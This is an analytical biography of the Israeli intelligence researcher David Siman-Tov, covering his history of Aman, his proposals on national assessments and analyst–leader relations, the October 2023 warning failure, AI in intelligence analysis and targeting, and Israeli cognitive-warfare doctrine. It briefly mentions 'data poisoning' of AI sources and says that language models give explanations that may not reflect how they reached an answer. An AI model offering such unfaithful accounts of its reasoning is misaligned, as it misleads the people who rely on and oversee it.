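# David Siman-Tov: career and work on intelligence research and cognitive warfare

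## Career, posts and main collaborators

David Siman-Tov, who also publishes as Dudi Siman Tov, is an Israeli researcher of intelligence and influence operations. He served in Israel's military intelligence for twenty-five years and is a lieutenant colonel in the reserves of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF). He is a senior researcher at the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), a policy research institute in Tel Aviv. He is also deputy head of the Institute for the Research of the Methodology of Intelligence (IRMI), which studies how intelligence officers do their work, and co-edits its journal, *Intelligence in Theory and in Practice*. His early publications are about the history and methods of intelligence. In recent years he has written mostly about attempts by states and movements to shape what people in other countries believe, and about how Israel should respond when it is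 the target.

Siman-Tov's one-paragraph official biography, INSS's *David Siman-Tov*, gives his rank, length of service and current posts, but no dates, education or positions he held in uniform. Mahmoud Muhareb, a researcher at the Arab Center for Research and Policy Studies, reviewed a book by Siman-Tov and Shay Hershkovitz in *مراجعة كتاب الاستخبارات العسكرية تخرج للضوء* (a review of "Military Intelligence Comes to Light"). Muhareb (2014) wrote that both men had spent a long period in the research department of military intelligence, so Siman-Tov was probably an analyst for a good part of his service. Neither Muhareb nor INSS records which desk he worked on, or when.

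According to his bylines, he was a senior researcher at INSS by June 2017, when he published a paper with Hershkovitz, and deputy head of IRMI by April 2022, when he wrote *How Artificial Intelligence Is Transforming Israeli Intelligence Collection*. He may have taken up either of these civilian posts years earlier.

### Aman, INSS and IRMI

Aman is the Hebrew short name of the Military Intelligence Directorate, part of the IDF general staff. It is the largest of Israel's three main intelligence organisations, according to *Israeli Defense Intelligence (IDI)*, a journal article on its reforms. The other two, the Mossad (foreign intelligence) and the Shin Bet (domestic security), report to the prime minister, while Aman reports to the chief of the general staff. Although Aman is a military body, it does work that civilian services do in many countries, including strategic assessments for the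 government.

Muhareb traces this unusual role to the size of the army. Israel kept a small standing force and relied on reservists, so the government needed several days' notice of an attack to call them up, and it made Aman responsible for providing that notice. In October 1973 Aman failed to do so, and Egypt and Syria took Israel by surprise in the Yom Kippur War. Much Israeli writing on intelligence, including Siman-Tov's, goes back to that failure.

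In Israeli intelligence, "research" means analysis. The Hebrew word *mehkar* covers both scholarly research and the assessment of collected information. The State Comptroller of Israel's *בית הספר למודיעין וארגון ההדרכה בחיל המודיעין* (2016), an audit of intelligence training, lists among Aman's duties to "collect and research" intelligence for the army and the defence establishment. Siman-Tov uses the word in the same way. In a 2018 paper on cyber, he and Noam Alon described as "research" the processing of information, which comes between collecting it and distributing the finished product.

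English versions of the department's name vary as a result. Yossi Kuperwasser, a retired brigadier general, ran it from 2001 to 2006. SpyCast's *Israeli Military Intelligence* describes him as former head of both the "research division" and the "research and analysis division", while his biography at the Jerusalem Institute for Strategy and Security, on the page *Israel Not Finished With Iran After US Airstrikes on Nuclear Sites*, uses "Analysis and Production Division". All three names refer to the same unit. Siman-Tov has been both an "intelligence researcher", which in Israel means an analyst, and a "researcher at INSS", which means a think-tank scholar.

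INSS dates from 2006, when it absorbed the Jaffee Center for Strategic Studies. It aimed to do basic research to academic standards and to contribute to public debate and the work of government, according to its statement at the front of a memorandum by Shmuel Even and Amos Granit, *קהילת המודיעין הישראלית — לאן?* ("The Israeli Intelligence Community: Where To?"). Its managing director is Tamir Hayman, who headed Aman from 2018 to 2021, according to Improve the News Foundation's *Tamir Hayman*.

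There is little evidence about who funds INSS. When the institute launched *עיונים במודיעין*, a journal on intelligence, in 2007, it thanked Israel and Shari Roizman for initiating and supporting its intelligence programme. That acknowledgement is almost twenty years old and covers only one programme, so it does not show who funds the work on foreign interference today.

IRMI belongs to the Israeli Intelligence Community Commemoration and Heritage Center, which commemorates the fallen of the intelligence services and preserves their history. The centre goes back to the mid-1980s, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Museums in Israel*. Its magazine, *מבט מל"מ* (2021), describes it as a non-profit association with a management committee and an address in Ramat Hasharon, near Tel Aviv. Kuperwasser heads IRMI. On its page of IRMI publications, *Methodology*, the centre names no funder. (Aman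 has a think tank of its own with a confusingly similar name, the Institute for Intelligence Research.)

The journal that Siman-Tov co-edits is mainly for intelligence practitioners. Its founders reasoned that because method emerges from practice, practitioners are the most interested in developing a theory of it and the best able to do so. Most of its authors come from the Israeli intelligence community, as the centre explains in *Intelligence in Theory and in Practices*. The first issue covered "jointness" (cooperation between agencies and branches), the second rapid change and the third big data.

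Former heads of Aman and of its research division run the two institutes where Siman-Tov works. This has advantages for someone who writes about Aman, especially access. It also means that much of his writing on intelligence is an insider's criticism, addressed largely to other insiders, rather than an outside audit.

### The book on Aman's first decade

Hershkovitz, Siman-Tov's co-author on the history of Aman, has worked in Israeli intelligence, the private sector and academia, and is now a senior research fellow at IRMI. The AbeBooks page *Shay Hershkovitz* gives their book's English title as *AMAN Comes to Light: Israeli Military Intelligence in the 1950s*. A restricted edition went to Israel's security bodies in 2010. Maarachot, the IDF's publishing house, published the public edition in 2013, after the military censor had removed parts of it.

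Siman-Tov and Hershkovitz studied how Aman acquired its structure, duties and standing with the government between 1948 and 1960, using published sources and Aman's archive. According to Muhareb, they concentrated on Aman's routine work rather than on a single famous affair or a series of exploits. Their fourteen chapters cover Aman's relations with politicians, the rest of the army, foreign partners and the other Israeli services, and then its internal parts, from electronic listening to the research department.

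The early years were rough. The army created the service in June 1948 inside the operations branch of the general staff, and only later made it a separate directorate. Three of its first four chiefs lost the job:

- Isser Be'eri went in December 1948, after half a year, over crimes and other offences.
- Binyamin Gibli went in 1955 because of the Lavon affair. In July 1954 an Aman cell made up mostly of Egyptian Jews had carried out sabotage attacks on civilian targets in Egypt, and the Egyptian authorities caught its members.
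- Yehoshafat Harkabi went in 1959, after a public call-up of reservists that nobody had announced as an exercise.

Aman nevertheless grew stronger. David Ben-Gurion returned as prime minister in November 1955 and began preparing for war with Egypt. He agreed to Harkabi's requests for larger budgets, and the collection and research departments expanded year after year. By the end of the period Aman was the government's assessor of the whole Arab–Israeli conflict, political and economic as well as military, and no other Israeli body could compete with it. This is the book's most relevant finding for Siman-Tov's later work, because the question of who checks the analysts is most pressing where one organisation does nearly all the national analysis.

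Other chapters touch on what would become his second subject, cognitive warfare. In the 1950s the research department directed Israel's psychological warfare against the Arab states. It aimed to influence Arab leaders and public opinion, destabilise the Egyptian government, weaken soldiers' will to fight and present Israel in a good light. After the 1956 war Aman set up a section for this work under a major who reported directly to Harkabi. In the same year Harkabi drew up a plan for economic warfare targeting Egyptian and Syrian cotton, Syrian wheat and barley, and both countries' currencies. Muhareb points out that the book does not record how far the plan was carried out or whether it worked.

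The book also covers Aman's ties with universities at length. Harkabi complained that his research department used only 30 to 40 per cent of the material it held, and that it did no deep work on Arab societies, politics or economies because military questions came first. Aman responded by founding a research centre at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Its declared purposes were to give Aman's assessments a firmer base and to spread the Israeli view of the Middle East abroad. The centre moved to Tel Aviv University in 1965 and later became the Moshe Dayan Center. Siman-Tov's career is therefore an example of an exchange between Aman and research institutes that is about as old as Aman.

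Muhareb's review is mostly exposition. He credits the authors with recording failures as well as successes and with not glorifying the service. He also notes that they examined the relations between the parties in the Lavon affair but stayed out of its most bitter dispute, over whether the defence minister, Pinhas Lavon, gave the order or Gibli gave it without him. Muhareb gives Chaim Herzog, who headed Aman twice, two different first names, both wrong.

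Two veterans of the research department, working in Aman's archive, wrote the book and were well placed to describe how the organisation functioned. But the censor cut their text, and readers of the public edition cannot tell what is missing. The book is safer as evidence on structure and relationships than on operations.

### Collaborators and the order of his work

Siman-Tov rarely works alone, and his choice of co-author usually reflects his subject. With Hershkovitz he moved from the history of intelligence to its methods. Their 2017 paper, *"גישה שיתופית" ביחסי מודיעין-קברניט ברמה הלאומית* (on a "collaborative approach" to relations between intelligence and national leaders), takes up the book's question of how close analysts should be to the politicians they serve. It also borrows a phrase from the book, Harkabi's description of intelligence as an aid to policy.

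By then he had also started writing about technology. In December 2013 he and a co-author who signed as "Ofer G." published "Intelligence 2.0", which proposed a new way of doing intelligence. His focus on cyber is clearest in Siman-Tov and Alon (2018), *הסייבר מחייב ומאפשר מהפכה בענייני מודיעין* ("Cyber Requires and Enables a Revolution in Intelligence Affairs"). They argued that the intelligence services still separated collectors from analysts, following a model from between the two world wars, and that digital networks had made this division artificial. They thought reform was slow because the old arrangement still produced good tactical results and nobody felt there was a crisis.

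Siman-Tov next wrote about artificial intelligence with Shmuel Even, a reserve colonel who had written for INSS on the structure of the intelligence community and who has since died. In *המחקר בקהילת המודיעין בעידן הבינה המלאכותית* ("Research in the Intelligence Community in the Age of Artificial Intelligence"), Even and Siman-Tov (2020) examined what the new tools could do for analysts and what hindered their adoption.

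Siman-Tov also worked on influence, and in 2019 he and Kuperwasser edited a collection on the "cognitive campaign", an organised effort to shape what an audience believes and so how it acts. INSS and IRMI produced the collection jointly. Siman-Tov wrote with Ofer Fridman about strategic communications, the planned use of a state's words and actions together, and with Inbal Orpaz about influence on social media.

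Siman-Tov remained interested in method, and in 2023 he published *פרקליט השטן* ("The Devil's Advocate"), a Hebrew book written with David Sternberg and Doron Matza. It covers Aman's supervision department, which has challenged the analysts' conclusions since the failure of 1973. Kobi Michael, who reviewed the book for INSS in *Intelligence Supervision*, praised its use of internal Aman documents, some of which are still classified and so do not appear in the printed text. The head of Aman wrote an introduction and gave the three writers his 2022 award for creative thinking. In the book, they thank Kuperwasser for his guidance and Even for help with parts of the writing.

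Since then the focus has shifted towards foreign interference, meaning deceptive activity by a foreign actor in another society's public debate. INSS's terms have changed too. The web address of one of its research areas still contains the words "cognitive warfare", but the heading is now *Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference*, a term from Western policy debate. This narrows the subject, because "cognitive warfare" can include what Israel does to others, whereas the area as INSS now describes it is about defending Israeli society against operations by Iranian, Russian, Muslim Brotherhood-affiliated and other actors, especially around elections, and about the lack of a national strategy to meet them. It also covers Wikipedia, AI tools and "data poisoning", the planting of slanted material in the sources from which AI systems learn or draw their answers. INSS does not name a head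 for the area in its description.

Siman-Tov's 2026 publications fit that programme closely. They include a March paper on Iran's strategic communications, which is also listed among the publications of Reut David, a younger colleague and research assistant. In July he criticised Israel's approach to foreign interference after a State Comptroller's report, and in November INSS and the FakeReporter research initiative published a study of interference before the Israeli elections. INSS's list of his work omits co-authors, so he may not have written every title on it alone.

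## How intelligence analysis should work, and what AI changes

After the 1973 war, Israel built up analysis in the Mossad, the Foreign Ministry and the army's regional commands so that ministers would hear competing views instead of relying on one organisation's opinion. Israelis call this "pluralism". Much of Siman-Tov's work on method deals with problems that pluralism did not solve.

### National assessments

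In a 2015 paper, Even and Siman-Tov described how pluralism worked in practice. Each agency wrote its own assessment and presented it to the government. Cooperation was voluntary, and nobody had to identify where the agencies disagreed before the assessments reached the cabinet. In earlier years, Aman had given one overall presentation of Israel's strategic situation, and the other agencies had then added their views. By 2015, the annual assessment had become a series of talks on separate subjects.

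The two authors argued that ministers had no time to spot the differences between the assessments and no tools for choosing between them. Less prominent subjects, such as the unrest that began in Tunisia in 2010 and spread across the Arab world, got too little attention. They also saw a danger in small, secretive agencies that have direct access to the prime minister and both assess a threat and act against it. Their example was the Mossad's failed attempt to kill the Hamas leader Khaled Mashal in Jordan in 1997.

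The United States and Britain each have a central body for intelligence assessment. The American National Intelligence Council drafts an assessment, circulates it to the agencies, seeks their agreement and records any remaining disagreement. The heads of the British agencies and officials from several ministries meet weekly in the Joint Intelligence Committee, under a neutral chair. Siman-Tov and Even did not want to copy either model. American critics complain that bargaining produces bland compromises and that every agency's view gets equal weight, however little that agency knows about the subject. The British committee has a small staff and relies on the Ministry of Defence for military questions.

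They proposed that Aman should again present one complete assessment. The other agencies would then present theirs, each in its own field, concentrating on where they differed. The heads of research would meet beforehand to separate what they agreed on from what they disputed, and everyone would express uncertainty on a common scale. They chose Aman because a reliable warning of war requires studying military and political questions together, and only Aman's research division did so.

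This would probably have made cabinet meetings more useful. It would also have returned the central role to the organisation that failed in 1973, and it helps only when the agencies disagree. They did not disagree in October 2023, when Hamas attacked from Gaza. No agency had warned of a war started by Hamas, according to the introduction to *Intelligence and October 7*, a Hebrew book by IRMI and the army's publishing house. Even if some people in the Mossad thought differently, the Mossad went along with the other agencies.

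### Analysts and leaders

In the 2015 paper, analysts still produce the assessment and leaders receive it. Two years later, Siman-Tov and Hershkovitz questioned that division of labour, which goes back to Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who later headed analysis at the CIA. In Kent's model, which intelligence officers call the "intelligence cycle", when a problem appears, analysts break it down, direct the collection of information, evaluate what comes in, form a hypothesis and deliver the result. The leader takes part only at the beginning and the end. Kent feared that with closer contact, analysts would lose their objectivity and, with it, the leader's trust.

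Siman-Tov and Hershkovitz thought that this suited only tactical questions. There is one answer to whether a platoon of tanks is at a certain spot, and anyone with a satellite photograph can check it. Whether an enemy regime is stable depends on who is asking and why. Its ruler wants to know if he will survive, while a neighbouring state may want to know if a peace treaty will hold. At the strategic level, they argued, there is no objective truth for analysts to discover, so leaders should judge an assessment by its relevance to their decisions. In what they called the "collaborative approach", strategic knowledge comes from a dialogue in which leaders reveal what they want to achieve and analysts interpret the other side in that light.

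They admitted that it was hard to put into practice. Israeli leaders had kept the intelligence community out of the peace initiative with Egypt, the Oslo process and the withdrawals from Lebanon and Gaza, perhaps because they feared leaks or did not want a partner. The standard objection, which Harkabi had called "intelligence tailoring", is that analysts who get too close to leaders start fitting their assessments to the policy. Siman-Tov and his co-author replied that interpretations must still rest on tactical facts, and that leaders must let analysts challenge them.

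Israel's policy towards Hamas was a hard test of this. From 2017 Israel eased civilian conditions in Gaza in return for quiet. Intelligence officers helped to shape and run it, although their job included warning the government if the policy was failing. Intelligence, military and political leaders all came to believe that Hamas was deterred, each for their own reasons. The introduction to the 2025 book describes the officers' role as over-involvement and as typical of relations between Israeli intelligence and political leaders. In 2017, Siman-Tov and Hershkovitz had instead seen too much distance between the two.

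One can defend their proposal because they wanted candour as well as closeness, and Israel seems to have had mainly closeness. Their theoretical claim is harder to defend. Whether Hamas intended to invade was a strategic question with a true answer. An assessment can be very relevant to a policy and still be false, and people who judge it only by its relevance have little reason to check whether it is true.

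*Bringing Politics Back In* (2024), an article on the causes of the surprise, attributes the response to warnings mainly to political leaders' worldviews and priorities. If that is right, more distance between analysts and leaders might not have helped Israel either, because even a perfectly independent analyst can fail when the leader does not want to hear the warning.

### Dissent inside Aman

Aman's supervision department, which is separate from the research division, did have staff whose job was to question assessments. A reviewer there can argue the opposite case as a devil's advocate, or use one of three methods that Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza call the shadow approach, alternative thinking and peer review. All four methods require the reviewer to set aside the existing assessment.

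Reviewers struggle to find a claim to attack because analysts often state their conclusions too vaguely or mix too many together. Constant attacks sour relations with the research division, and a reviewer who loses touch with its discussions cannot respond in time. The three authors therefore recommend combining confrontation with dialogue. They also found that the department is most effective when the head of Aman trusts its chief, which makes its independence rather fragile. Attempts to establish supervision in the Mossad and the Shin Bet failed, as did a joint body for the whole community, which Even and Siman-Tov had recommended in 2015.

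Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza defend a permanent department on the grounds that people protect their egos and analysts need outsiders to see their blind spots. The book's motto is that without an institution of supervision there is no culture of supervision. The three writers judge the department more by whether it stimulates competition between interpretations than by how often it is right. This standard is forgiving, because a department could meet it and still fail to foresee a war.

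In his review, Michael agreed with nearly all of this. His one clear criticism was that the book used the Netherlands as a foreign case alongside the United States and Britain; he would have preferred Germany, France or Italy. He published the review in January 2024 and did not discuss the attack three months earlier, although it was the obvious test of the book.

### The failure of 7 October 2023

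At least five warning signs reached Aman and the army's Southern Command on the night before the attack, according to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*. One of them involved dozens of mobile-phone SIM cards. Officers explained the signs away. Israeli intelligence also had Hamas's attack plan, known as "Jericho Wall", and reports from soldiers who watched the border. Senior officers remained confident despite all of this.

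Uri Bar-Yosef, who studies surprise attacks, concludes in a chapter of the 2025 book that the mechanisms for control and doubt failed in 2023 as they had in 1973. Hanauer and Connell (2024) include the silencing of dissent among the causes in their title, *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*. Aman evidently had an institution for supervision but lacked the culture to support it. Aharon Haliva, who headed Aman during the 2023 failure, had supported the publication of "The Devil's Advocate".

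Experts disagree about what else went wrong. Bar-Yosef thinks Israel also failed badly at collecting information. In *"הסערה המושלמת" שהביאה לכישלון המודיעין ב־7 באוקטובר* ("The 'Perfect Storm' That Led to the Intelligence Failure of 7 October"), Kuperwasser argues that analysts had enough information but misjudged its meaning.

Siman-Tov's own explanation, in another chapter written with Ofer Guterman and Ehud Eiran, is that Aman gradually stopped treating the warning of war as its main task. Aman gave warning the most weight after 1973. From the 1990s it put intelligence for targets and operations first, and in the last decade it adopted "intelligence superiority" as its new ideal. This would help explain why the services that failed in Gaza did so well against Hezbollah and Iran, because they had spent years preparing for operations of that kind.

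Siman-Tov had shared some of the thinking that he now criticises. In INSS's *Sudden Attack*, an April 2020 review of a book by Bar-Yosef, he wrote that warning of a surprise military attack "seems less relevant". He pointed out that Israel had started its recent wars itself and that Syria was unlikely to attack. But he also warned that good intelligence collection does not protect against mistaken preconceptions, which fairly describes Israel's failure before the Hamas attack of October 2023.

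His 2018 paper on cyber has a similarly mixed record. Siman-Tov and Alon predicted significant intelligence failures if the services kept the old intelligence cycle. They wanted analysts to do much of their own collection and to work in joint teams with collectors. A major failure did come, but the introduction to the 2025 book lists permanent joint teams and analysts' direct access to raw material among the changes that blurred professional roles and eroded skills.

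### What Even and Siman-Tov expected of AI

By 2020 analysts had far more raw material than they could read. The 2020 INSS paper by Even and Siman-Tov, titled in English *Research in the Intelligence Community in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, takes its framework from John Launchbury, an official at DARPA, the US defence department's advanced research agency. Launchbury compared AI systems by four abilities: perceiving the world outside the machine, learning from examples, abstracting (applying knowledge at a higher level) and reasoning, which here means that a user can follow how the system got from the data to its conclusion. He divided AI into three "waves".

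| Wave | How it works | Perceiving | Learning | Abstracting | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Experts write rules and the machine applies them, as in tax software | Low | None | None | High |
| Second | Neural networks find statistical patterns in many examples | High | High | Low | Low |
| Third (still in development in 2020) | Models use context, learn from few examples and explain their results | High | High | Medium | High |

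A second-wave system can identify a T-72 tank in a photograph with high probability, but it cannot cite the silhouette, the tracks or the 125 mm gun as its reasons, as a human analyst would. Even and Siman-Tov thought that such systems would still be very useful for sorting huge volumes of material, flagging unusual activity and helping to expose forgeries. The systems could also give collectors and analysts a shared, constantly updated picture that showed where information was missing. A comprehensive national assessment, which takes a long time to write, could become available for leaders to consult at any moment.

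They also hoped that machines would check human judgement. An analyst assessing whether a country is heading for an uprising reasons from the logic of the situation, while a machine compares the data with what is normal there and with past uprisings. Because the machine doesn't rely on the analyst's reasoning, it may catch an error that a group of like-minded analysts would miss.

War is much harder to predict. A statistical model needs many comparable examples; a system that reads handwriting needs 50,000 to 100,000. Wars between states are few and each is different, so there is no representative sample from which to predict the next. The two authors add that a statistical system can find a correlation, such as arson rising with the temperature, but cannot explain it.

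Yet they also list warning of war among the expected gains. The two claims are compatible if the machine learns what an enemy does on ordinary days, for which there is plenty of data, and flags departures from it. Somebody must then decide what each departure means, which is difficult because war is rare. Suppose that a detector catches every preparation for war and raises a false alarm on only 1 per cent of ordinary days. If war comes once in ten years, officers will see about 36 false alarms for every real one, and will get used to explaining alarms away. On the night of 6 October 2023 officers noticed the SIM cards, but a better detector would not have shown them what the cards meant.

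The paper warns that analysts and leaders may reject a conclusion that nobody can explain to them, but may also stop checking a system's conclusions after a run of successes. Enemies can plant false information in the open databases it relies on. Software can also repeat one mistake many times, at high speed and on several machines at once. In Even and Siman-Tov's example, a system identifies workers carrying tools as combatants.

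They were also worried about escalation. Machines can respond faster than people can think, and leaders may come to rely on them for that reason. A government might treat an optimistic simulation as a reliable forecast and be tempted into an operation. But better simulations might also restrain a government by showing it how badly a war could go. They did not try to say which effect would be stronger.

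### Translation and targeting

In their 2020 paper, Even and Siman-Tov wrote that machine translation was not accurate enough, and they treated poor language processing as a serious constraint on strategic analysis. Eighteen months later, in April 2022, Siman-Tov reported highly accurate machine translation from Arabic and Persian into Hebrew, though he gave no error rates. Aman was giving up some of its human translators and having other staff train the software. Analysts could now read the raw material without waiting for the collection units.

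He also reported that Aman had used AI to identify many targets in real time during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, the first time it had done so in a campaign. The software combined many layers of geographical information and looked for anomalies. His article is good evidence that Aman used AI for targeting, but not of how well the system worked, because he did not say how often it was wrong or how officers checked its suggestions.

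He argued that the new tools required new jobs. An "information researcher" would analyse large bodies of data, using language processing, network analysis and mapping. An "information specialist" would turn an intelligence problem into one that a machine can learn, choose a measure of success, direct collection and study the errors. The second job matters particularly for targeting, where somebody has to decide which mistakes are acceptable.

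Siman-Tov advised the services to begin using AI in processes that do not threaten life, so that cautious officers could learn to trust it. He also warned that giving a machine responsibility for attacks could have devastating consequences. Aman had already used AI to choose targets a year before he gave this advice.

### How the forecasts have aged

Today's language models do much of what the 2020 paper expected from the third wave. They can learn a task from a few examples and give reasons in ordinary prose. Even and Siman-Tov thought that leaders might accept machine assessments once machines could answer questions and explain themselves in detail. That condition is only partly met, because a model's explanation may not describe how it actually reached its answer. This makes the old problem of opacity harder to notice, and an officer who would have distrusted a probability given without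 reasons may be too easily persuaded by a well-written paragraph.

In 2022 Siman-Tov wrote that machines could not yet ask questions or summarise research insights well enough. Models now do both routinely, but it is unclear whether they do so well enough for intelligence work. A summary of an enemy's intentions has to allow for deception, and a model can write a fluent summary while overlooking a crucial report.

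Language models also tend to favour their own output over other people's work. This weakens the hope that machines will correct human bias, at least where the same model writes and reviews an assessment.

Israel's experience supports the warning about over-reliance. According to the introduction to the 2025 book, the services became much better at finding targets thanks to cyber collection and later data and AI, but worse at interpreting an enemy's intentions. Their impressive access to information, largely through cyber, made them falsely certain that they knew Hamas in detail. Nobody has separated AI's effect from that of the older technologies.

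AI also makes supervision harder, though more supervision is the obvious remedy. In passages that Michael quotes, Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza had noted that the supervision department is tiny compared with the organisation it checks, and that the flood of data widens the gap. Its staff were also falling behind in technical skill while the rest of Aman was trusting automation more.

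## The cognitive campaign and strategic communications

Aman directed psychological warfare in the 1950s, but the term "cognitive campaign" is much newer. In *The Cognitive Campaign*, Kuperwasser and Siman-Tov (2019) define it as the actions and tools that a party to a conflict uses to influence what chosen audiences perceive and believe, or to stop others from doing so. The aim is for the audience "to adopt the perception of reality held by the side wielding the effort", which makes that side's goals easier to reach. The collection came out as INSS Memorandum 197 and as the fourth issue of IRMI's journal.

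### Older terms and the new one

Saar Raveh helped found the IDF's Centre for Cognitive Operations in 2005. In the collection's Hebrew edition, he writes that the army had previously planned psychological operations and military deception and engaged in hasbara, which he treats as a synonym for propaganda.

Psychological operations target an enemy's morale and loyalties. In September 2005, for instance, Israel dropped leaflets over Gaza that blamed Hamas for the deaths of Palestinian civilians. Deception leads enemy commanders to misread the facts. Egypt did this in 1973 by disguising its preparations for war as an exercise. Propaganda openly promotes one side's case. In 2012, for example, the IDF published videos of rockets being launched from populated parts of Gaza.

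A cognitive campaign can combine all of these with diplomacy and force. The 2005 leaflets were part of such a campaign. Rockets had exploded at a Hamas victory rally in the Jabalia refugee camp, and Hamas blamed Israel and resumed its attacks. Israel bombed and shelled Gaza, and also gave the media pictures of its troops massing, set off sonic booms over the territory and sent residents recorded messages. After three days Hamas announced that it would stop firing rockets. Raveh considers the combination a success, though the bombing alone might have been enough.

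Raveh also classifies operations by how well they hide the sender. In "white" operations the sender is known, in "grey" ones he does not identify himself but others may work out who he is, and in "black" ones he stays hidden. His white examples come from Israel's 2005 withdrawal from Gaza, when the centre put up billboards and handed out children's colouring books about the life Palestinians might have afterwards. People took the books eagerly, although they knew the source. The centre also wrote a song, but the chief of staff rejected a plan to broadcast it on an Arab network. Hamas still presented the withdrawal as its own victory, and it won the Palestinian election in 2006.

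### Siman-Tov's case for a national defence

Siman-Tov's own chapter is mainly about defending Israel against other countries' campaigns. It grew out of a working group that he led at INSS in 2018, with members from government ministries, the army and the intelligence community. His argument has five steps:

1. Foreign states can damage a democracy through covert information operations, which he calls "cognitive subversion". They may try to sway an election, weaken trust in institutions, change public opinion on a strategic question or harm the economy with rumours.
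2. Other democracies have started to respond. Denmark, for example, drew up an eleven-stage plan after its intelligence service warned of Russian disinformation.
3. Israel has several bodies that try to influence others but almost none that protect its own public debate. A committee led by the National Cyber Directorate prepares for elections, but it concentrates on technical attacks.
4. The state must first decide what it is defending and which interventions are illegitimate. He suggests drawing the line at covert activity, to protect freedom of expression.
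5. A permanent committee, perhaps in the Prime Minister's Office, should then bring together ministries, intelligence services and civil society groups. Including these groups would also restrain the state.

The chapter has little evidence that Israel was already under serious attack. It mentions fake Iranian news sites, which Siman-Tov thinks could be a small part of something much larger, and he once qualifies the threat with "if it exists". His case therefore depends mostly on what had happened in other countries. The distinction he draws in the fourth step also needs a second test, because Israelis who post anonymously also hide their identity, and a foreign government can broadcast openly on its own television channel.

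### Cognitive intelligence

To plan a campaign, or to recognise an enemy's, an intelligence service has to know the audience. In the collection, Michael and Kuperwasser call this knowledge "cognitive intelligence". They distinguish "basic cognition", meaning people's lasting beliefs, values and identity, from "situational cognition", meaning how they understand a particular event. Situational cognition is easier to influence, but it depends on basic cognition.

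In the Hebrew edition, three serving Aman officers give the example of army warnings to leave a combat zone. They say the experience of becoming refugees is central to how Palestinians see the world, so it affects whether they will leave when warned. An analyst who helps write such a warning must find out whether people are willing and able to leave.

The officers recommend starting with basic facts about the population, such as age, work and education. The analyst then studies its culture and history, follows what the media, politicians and the public are discussing, and identifies the people the audience trusts. He also looks for tensions to exploit, such as those between Hamas's leaders inside and outside the Palestinian territories. Social media can mislead him, because people censor themselves when they know their government is watching.

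According to the three officers, everyone who carried out cognitive operations agreed that this research was essential, but the army had not settled what it was, how to do it or who was responsible. They wanted a new profession of "cognition intelligence officer", with its own training and a team of social scientists, linguists, regional experts and data analysts.

Two other Aman officers, who sign as Colonel A and Major A, warn in the collection that an intelligence officer who helps shape reality may see it less clearly. Israel later had this problem with its policy towards Hamas. A service that runs influence operations and also judges their success has a similar conflict of interest.

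### Three approaches and no common framework

In *A Rose By Any Other Name?* (2020), Siman-Tov and Fridman asked whether Israel had an equivalent of what NATO countries call strategic communications. They adopted a definition that covers everything an actor says and does to achieve its objectives in a contested environment. They found three separate approaches in Israel. A Hebrew version of the article followed in August 2020.

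Hasbara, the oldest, explains Israel's actions, usually after the event. Israel's first foreign minister, Moshe Sharett, planned a bureau for it, but his colleagues thought actions mattered more than words. Foreign criticism grew after the wars of 1967 and 1973, and in 1974 the government created a Ministry of Hasbara, which closed within about a year because of rivalry between ministries. A coordinating forum set up in the late 1990s faced the same rivalry. After the 2006 Lebanon war, the State Comptroller blamed poor coordination, and the government established a National Information Directorate in the Prime Minister's Office.

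The idea of a cognitive campaign came from the Israeli army, whose commanders concluded in the early 2000s that Palestinian and Israeli opinion was critical to their success. The army then set up the Centre for Cognitive Operations. The centre soon lost influence, but the idea revived after 2011 with social media and the "campaign between wars", Israel's continuous effort to weaken its enemies short of war. In 2018 the army moved its department for influencing foreign audiences into the Operations Directorate, and later renamed it the Influence Department.

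The Foreign Ministry introduced public diplomacy in the mid-2000s because "hasbara" had come to sound apologetic and, abroad, like propaganda. Public diplomacy is supposed to be a long-term dialogue with foreign publics that also covers culture, business and technology. The army then adopted it too and began showing foreigners its soldiers' sport, education and cultural life.

Hasbara, public diplomacy and the cognitive campaign all fall short of strategic communications. Hasbara comes too late to shape policy, and public diplomacy leaves out the use of force. The cognitive campaign comes closest because it combines words with actions, but it is largely military and each institution interprets it differently. Siman-Tov and Fridman attribute these shortcomings to the army's dominance, a culture that prefers improvisation to theory, and an old anxiety about Israel's legitimacy that makes it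 hard for Israelis to tell criticism of a policy from rejection of the state.

### Does the lack of a framework do harm?

Siman-Tov and Fridman cite the Israeli army's large operation in the Lebanese town of Bint Jbeil in 2006. The army chose the town partly because Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, had given a famous victory speech there in 2000. Soldiers filmed an Israeli flag going up over Hezbollah's base, but the army spokesman's unit refused to publish the footage because it was not professional enough.

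Vatikay (2021) made similar complaints in *National Strategic Communications*, which found many problems in how Israel had communicated during that year's fighting in Gaza. In 2026, Ynet's *Winning the narrative* reported that Israel still had no single body coordinating its wartime messages.

But these failures have other possible causes. The army already had a concept and a dedicated centre in 2006, but its units failed to cooperate at Bint Jbeil. The National Information Directorate did not end the complaints, although its head attended cabinet meetings. Siman-Tov and Fridman concede in the Hebrew version that much criticism of hasbara was really criticism of policy.

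Some messages also conflict regardless of who coordinates them. A government at war wants to frighten the enemy, reassure its own citizens and win sympathy abroad, but each audience hears what is said to the others. About a week into the June 2025 campaign against Iran, the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, said that Israel had to be ready for prolonged fighting. INSS's *The Importance of a Communication Strategy* (2025) reports that many Israelis, including bereaved families and relatives of hostages, took this as indifference to what they had already suffered. Better planning might have improved the wording. Messages like this one plausibly do harm, but nobody has shown that states with a single communications framework generally do better.

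### Iran's campaign in March 2026

Siman-Tov, Danny Citrinowicz and Reut David applied these ideas to an enemy during the war that Israel called Operation Roaring Lion. Their paper, *Iran's Strategic Communications in the Campaign* (2026), argues that Iran was using three kinds of pressure together.

The missiles and drones came first. In the summer of 2025, Iran presented at least some of its strikes as attacks on important military, research and infrastructure sites. In 2026, it fired throughout the day at targets across Israel and in the Gulf states, and used cluster warheads extensively. The three authors infer that the main purpose was to exhaust civilians so that Israel and the Gulf states would press Washington to stop.

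Iran then used public messages to warn each audience how the war would hurt them. It told Americans that Israel had dragged them into an expensive war, and it told Gulf states that it would spare them if they stayed out. Israelis received threatening calls and texts. Iranian officials also made false claims of victories and captured soldiers.

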